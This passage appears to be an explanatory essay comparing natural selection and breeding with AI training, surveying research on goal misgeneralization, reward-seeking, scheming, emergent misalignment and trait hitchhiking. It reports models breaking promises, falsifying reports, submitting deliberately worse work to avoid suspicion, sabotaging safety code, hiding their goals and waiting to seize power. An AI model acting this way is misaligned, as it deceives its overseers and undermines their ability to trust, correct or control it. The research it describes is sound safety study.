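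A longer version of the argument appeared in 2026, with dogs as its main example. Over thousands of years of living with people, dogs have acquired smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack anyone without provocation, and the exceptions are mainly those people bred for aggression. Criticizing dogs for failing to maximize their fitness is odd, because the people who bred them wanted good companions.

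This version also combines breeding with human learning. Each resembles gradient descent in one respect:

| Process | Who or what sets the reward | What each correction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody; surroundings and rivals decide which genes spread | How common each gene is |
| Selective breeding | The breeder | How common each gene is |
| Learning within a lifetime | Mostly the genome | Connections in one brain |
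| Gradient descent | The developers | Potentially every weight in one network |

Control over the reward matters because the human brain can make cheating, bullying and manipulation feel good, and parents have to work against that. An AI developer can choose not to reward such behavior. *The Selfish Machine* describes a similar hope. Natural selection is so competitive that we might expect any creature it produces to share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, but optimists think AI can avoid these vices because people make it.

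Breeders still don't get exactly what they want. People bred pugs for flat faces, which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Selection can also have unintended results without a breeder. Deer and antelope can hardly tell orange from green, so an orange coat hides a tiger from its prey almost as well as a green one would. Selection acted only on what the prey could see, and the coat ended up bright orange to us. Similarly, a developer's tests may leave an AI free to vary in every way that they miss.

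*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models AI systems as a population in which those that do well on alignment tests pass on their traits, such as training data and design. In most of the simulations, deceptive models came to dominate. They scored well on the tests but had little of the value the tests were meant to measure. No single remedy prevented this without greatly reducing performance. Fitness, honesty and true value improved together only when more capable evaluators were combined with tests that changed along with the models. Because the simulation assumes that deceptive traits exist and pass from model to model, it cannot show how common they are in real systems, but it gives reason to doubt that choosing the best-behaved models is enough.

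### Options that a breeder cannot offer

A more serious objection is that the breeding comparison leaves out what happened to humans after selection had shaped their drives. Foragers had few ways to satisfy their desires, and industry gave their descendants far more, including contraceptives and sweeteners. On this argument, an AI that gained the power to overrule people would likewise go from the limited choices of a helpful assistant to nearly unlimited ones, and it would probably find better ways to satisfy its preferences than serving us.

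Contraception is not quite that kind of case, because a breeder who thought of the pill could have handed it out and watched what happened. The difficulty would have been thinking of it. In the invented example of designs S and D, handing it out occasionally would have favoured the women who valued descendants.

We can't safely test whether an AI would seize power by giving it a real opportunity to do so. Increasing its power gradually may not reveal its intentions, because an AI that plans to seize power has every reason to behave well while it is weak, like a general who plans a coup but commands only a single battalion. We could instead try to convince the AI that it could take over when it couldn't, but a capable AI might find this implausible and see through the trick.

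Both methods have some value, since a disloyal general may be impatient or careless, and a series of small increases in power gives many chances to notice disloyalty. But the evidence is weaker when the stakes are highest. Christiano's prediction that breeding would keep working far beyond human abilities therefore depends on friendly overseers noticing trouble at each stage, before the next increase in power.

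### MacAskill's review and a reply

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill called evolution a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of how training works, and for showing that a system may not do what you trained it to do once conditions change. But he thought it was a bad analogy for judging how hard alignment is.

His most basic reason was that evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce creatures that would maximize their fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He also listed four things that developers can do and evolution could not:

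- Observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones that they design to bring out bad behaviour.
- Shape an individual mind in detail throughout its training, instead of choosing among minds that random genomes produce.
- Look inside the network with interpretability tools, which give a partial view of how it works.
- Train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

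One reader of both the book and the review replied that MacAskill had misread the role of evolution in the book. The reader argued that the fourth chapter uses humans and examples from AI to show only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood, which supports the mild conclusion that alignment is not trivial. The book reaches its much stronger conclusion by adding that some complications are hard to notice and hard to correct. Some might appear only after an AI has deliberated for a long time, reflected on itself and changed, or built other AIs.

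The reply adds that MacAskill's list is mostly off topic, because the chapter is about what a single run of gradient descent does to a network, while most of the list is about how people inspect the results and adjust the training. Testing and interpretability are ways to detect complications, and detailed shaping and training against power are ways to correct them. But the reply says the strange behaviour of current models described in the book shows that these methods do not yet work well. It also says MacAskill ignored the hardest cases.

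Another participant doubted that the book distinguishes so finely between a single training run and the whole development process, and thought few readers would notice if it did. If the chapter covers only the single run, this critic argued, the book needs to explain how its argument extends to training in practice, where people examine the results and make changes. The defender thought general readers could work this out from the claims that strange goals are hard to detect and that corrections often fail to carry over to new conditions.

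The defender is right that nothing on MacAskill's list makes the link between training and preferences simple. CoinRun alone shows this, and it involves no biology. In the human case, the resulting minds were also capable enough to invent the conditions that exposed the difference between what they were selected for and what they wanted.

MacAskill is right that the comparison doesn't show how difficult alignment is. Nobody was inspecting the results of natural selection, so we can't infer from them how often developers who do inspect their models will find a problem in time. His list is also relevant to the book's conclusion, which is about what developers will fail to do as well as what gradient descent does without intervention. The comparison with evolution cannot settle the disagreement between MacAskill, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 per cent, and the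 book, which treats catastrophe as nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI.

His claim that developers will be trying needs some qualification. Trying helps when it leads them to train the AI on the conditions that matter, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in some of their training levels. It helps much less with opportunities to seize power, because developers can only imitate those in training.

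The human example also supports some of the book's added premises better than others. People reflect on their inherited desires and sometimes reject them, as Tegmark pointed out, so there is a precedent for the idea that some changes come only with reflection. Humans provide no precedent for AIs that build other AIs, because people have never designed their children's minds.

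## What each reading recommends for training AI systems

If contraception is goal misgeneralization, developers should vary the conditions of training or change which goals a system learns most easily. If it is specification gaming, they should repair the reward. Someone who separates the brain's rewards from the values people learn would monitor both. Researchers have tried versions of all these remedies on neural networks. Varying the conditions worked well in simple games, but it may have a serious side effect in current language models.

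### Varying the training conditions

In the S and D example, occasional exposure to contraceptives changed which design won. Randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels had a similar effect, and when Langosco and colleagues raised that share, the agents ran past the coin even less often. The levels had always had varied, program-generated layouts, but that variety only taught the agents to get past obstacles, not to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand wall.

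The maze experiments from the same paper are less encouraging. An agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and made the region larger each time. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The results probably differ from CoinRun because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to cheese placed nearby, whereas an agent that runs right can miss a randomly placed coin.

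Developers can also add variety by letting each training episode run longer. *Goal Misgeneralization* tested this in Monster Gridworld, where an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. Within 100 steps it had destroyed the monsters and reached a stage where only apples were useful, so it learned to stop seeking shields.

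In all these experiments, the researchers knew which condition was missing because they had left it out themselves, but a developer who trains a general assistant has to guess what is missing.

### Changing what a system learns most easily

Developers can also try to make the intended goal easier to learn than the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offering it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training rewards fitted "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learns.

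Before reinforcement learning begins, language models learn a great deal from predicting human text and then usually from examples of good answers. The research group Geodesic studies how this starting point affects the outcome. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviours that are already common gain the most from training. A behaviour that the model never tries cannot earn a reward. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of human desire, in which brains that could plan worked with the pleasures already in place.

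If this is right, the best time to instil honesty is before heavy reinforcement learning starts. Pope points out that language models' training data contains human values. That would be a practical advantage, provided that the model acts on those values often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Variety and reward-seeking

The CoinRun agent had no concept of being scored. A large language model, however, has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and may learn to predict what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward, and then do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

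In the S and D example, variety favoured D, the design that aims at what selection scores. In AI training the score is the reward, which is an imperfect measure of how well the system does the task developers want done. Moving the coin distinguishes a system that tries to get the coin from one that just goes right. But no new level distinguishes a system that tries to get the coin from one that does whatever the grader rewards, because the grader rewards getting the coin. When the grader makes mistakes, training favours the system that seeks reward.

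In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether this happens in practice. They studied four checkpoints (copies saved at different points) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a long run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

They began with style choices that have no right answer, such as whether code should put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on about 9,000 invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, which implied that OpenAI's grader prefers single marks and its leadership prefers double. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks. A model that follows its grader will use single marks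 in the first case and double in the second, and a model that follows the leadership will do the opposite.

The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

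The measure compares the two copies. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which a model uses feature f after learning that the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. Then

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A positive Δ_f means the model agrees with the grader. The logit converts a rate to log-odds, which keeps the comparison fair for features that a model almost always or almost never uses.

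On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

The researchers then replaced style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke it, and the last column applies the formula to those rates:

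| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

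The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to have their effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and got a null result. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or it may have had too little reinforcement learning to become one.

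### The effect of variety at fixed compute

The o3 results concern the amount of training rather than its variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computing power over more varied tasks will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as reward-seeking.

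An invented example shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at a task in two ways. One is a trick that works only on that task, and the other is to work out what the grader wants, which works on every task. At the start the model uses the trick 1,000 times as often. Each round of training doubles the weight of both methods on the task in question, but because the general method is the same everywhere, its gains carry over to the other tasks. The developers can afford 12 rounds. With n tasks, each trick gets 12/n rounds while the general method gets all 12, so the weight of the general method relative to the trick ends at

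2^(12 − 12/n) / 1,000

| Number of tasks | Rounds per task | General method relative to trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.05 |

With one task, the general method stays as rare as it was, but with six it catches up. *Physics of RL* describes a more careful toy model with a similar result. In that model, enough diversity in training makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed. The invented example has a limit because the developers have only 12 rounds. If the trick had started out 5,000 times as common, the general method would not have overtaken it however they divided the rounds.

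Reward-seeking is not the only general method, however, since "find out what the user needs and do it" also works on every task. Suppose this honest method starts out ten times as common as reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards both, they grow at the same rate and the honest method keeps its lead. But if the grader sometimes makes a mistake that only the reward-seeker exploits, reward-seeking doubles in that round relative to the honest method. After four such rounds, reward-seeking would be more common, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

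Varying the training, the remedy for CoinRun, still works against narrow proxies, but its effect on a language model depends on which general strategies the model already has and how often the grader is wrong. Developers who use it also need to consider the other remedies.

### Different motives behind the same score

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the human case to distinguish motives that could lead to a high score. Some people might value fitness itself, others might value something close to it, and others might pursue fitness as a means to power.

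Three hypothetical women have access to contraceptives. The first wants as many descendants as possible and has ten children. The second loves sex and babies and is content with two. The third wants to found a dynasty that will rule the country, and has ten because she calculates that she needs a large family to do it. Selection favours the first and third equally, however often it is repeated, because it depends only on the number of children. The first and third would behave differently if the third seized power by some other means, because she would then have no reason to keep having children.

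Carlsmith worries about an AI like the third woman, which he calls a schemer. It does well in training so that its developers will not change it, and waits until it can pursue its own aims. The CoinRun agent resembles the second woman, and varied training is a good remedy for it. Varied training does little against a schemer, because the third woman adapts to each new condition as well as the first woman does.

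Højmark and colleagues' measure detects any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, so it can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer, which wants approval to protect some other goal, either. They expect both kinds to behave badly without supervision. The first would have nothing to aim at when no grader is present, and the schemer would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about.

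Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect fewer schemers than reward-seekers. The "fitness" in its title means an AI's success in training, not reproduction. A schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should score well, while a system whose goal is to score well can skip that step. D was at a similar disadvantage in the ancestral environment because it had to reason about descendants. Redwood Research also thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and treats reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motives that training would favour.

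### Repairing the reward

If people who drink diet soda are gaming a faulty specification, the lesson for developers is to fix the specification. Mice have a sugar sensor in the gut that corrects their taste for sweeteners, and developers could similarly add another grader that checks something the first one ignores. If a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, the added grader might run tests the model has never seen, or check whether the model edited the test files.

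Loopholes are worth closing because models find them without being told to look. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in flaw: a reward the model could tamper with, scoring by a proxy measure, self-evaluation, or rules that applied only in some contexts. The models often learned to exploit these flaws.

A second check can also fail, as the gut's does with MDG, the modified glucose that the body cannot burn. A capable model may also learn to hide from a check. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Training against a check that catches only obvious cheating rewards cheating that is harder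 to see.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect proxy is hackable, so developers cannot expect a perfect reward. They can still aim for one that makes doing the task as intended easier than cheating. A mouse's gut doesn't identify energy perfectly, but it works because nothing in the mouse's normal diet resembles MDG.

### How a faulty reward changes other behaviour

Fixing a flawed reward matters beyond the task it scores, because specification gaming can lead to wider misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model trained only to predict text and taught it ways to cheat on programming tests, through invented documents or instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training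 that they knew it could cheat on. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, before any test could fail.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding what it wanted. The training had not rewarded sabotage or lying about its goals. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks where it acted on its own.

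One remedy, called inoculation prompting, changed only the instructions. The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The reward rule was the same with and without the statement, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A model that has read a lot of human writing associates breaking rules with other kinds of wrongdoing. If it earns rewards for cheating that it takes to be forbidden, it seems to learn that it is the kind of system that does forbidden things. When the same act is permitted, it no longer implies this. Similarly, a child who wins at cards by bluffing doesn't usually become a liar, because the players have all agreed to allow it.

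The faulty reward produces specification gaming, and the model generalizes from it to settings where nobody rewarded cheating, much as in goal misgeneralization. This may also make the model more likely to game the next reward. Højmark and colleagues applied their test to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents about the grader mentioned none of the cheats.

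MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model the cheats in advance and chose tasks that allowed them, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen but not how common it is. Inoculation is only a partial remedy. It leaves the cheating in place, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with it still generalized badly in some settings.

### Monitoring the reward and the traits that spread with it

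On the two-level account, a good reward does not guarantee good values, so developers have to measure what a model has learned as well as its score. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) take a method for doing this from evolutionary biology. They treat each question-answer pair as a member of a population, and training as a process that makes some pairs more common.

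Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and T the model's average for that trait. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation that Grafen used for genes. The average of ω is always 1, so we don't need to divide by it. The last term covers changes in the trait scores of individual answers. It is zero for traits that anyone can judge from the answer alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

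In an invented example, a model answers half its questions correctly. A user suggests an answer each time, and the model agrees with the suggestion in 60 per cent of its correct answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, or 40 per cent overall. One training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong answers by 0.8. Agreement rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, although the reward depended only on correctness. The 4-point increase equals the covariance between agreement and the probability multiplier. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

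They first tested the equation in an artificial system small enough to calculate everything exactly, with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that no answer showed could not change, just as selection cannot change a trait that does not vary.

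They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer that was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. They measured sycophancy as how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong one. Models trained on suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change throughout.

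The experiment is a small-scale version of the sugar story. Agreeing with the user was a good proxy for being right, and the model was never rewarded for agreement itself. If the developers had measured agreement during training, they could have seen the model coming to rely on it. From the reward alone, they would have seen only that the model was getting better at arithmetic.

The method requires developers to decide in advance which traits to measure. It is also harder to apply to traits inside the network, because the way a model represents a trait may change during training. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measure alongside the reward. A sudden rise in a model's preference for the grader over its developers might be a sign that the grader has begun to reward something the developers did not intend, though they say this needs further testing.

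### Evidence for someone who rejects the comparison

Readers who reject the analogy between evolution and gradient descent can still reach most of these recommendations. CoinRun, Monster Gridworld and the Anthropic experiment involve no biology. Biologists discovered the Price equation, but it describes any population whose members become more or less common, so it does not depend on the analogy either.

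Such a person would give more weight to evidence collected during training, which nobody could collect for our ancestors. Developers can compare saved copies of the same model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3 and vigji did with Olmo. They can also look inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. Anthropic's researchers also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is evidence that the model was using it.

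Critics like Pope and Turner would still see the way people acquire values within a lifetime as a useful source of hypotheses. The inoculation result fits that comparison better than the one with natural selection. What a model learned from a reward depended on how it interpreted the rewarded act, while a gene spreads according to its effects, regardless of how anyone interprets them.

Critics of the comparison would also take the difference between o3 and Olmo as a sign that reward-seeking depends on details such as the quality of the graders and the model's starting point. If selection for a score reliably produced minds that pursue something other than what their designers wanted, most models that undergo heavy reinforcement learning should show reward-seeking. Two models are too few to settle the question, and the tests so far use much shorter tasks than the ones where a failure would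 do the most harm.
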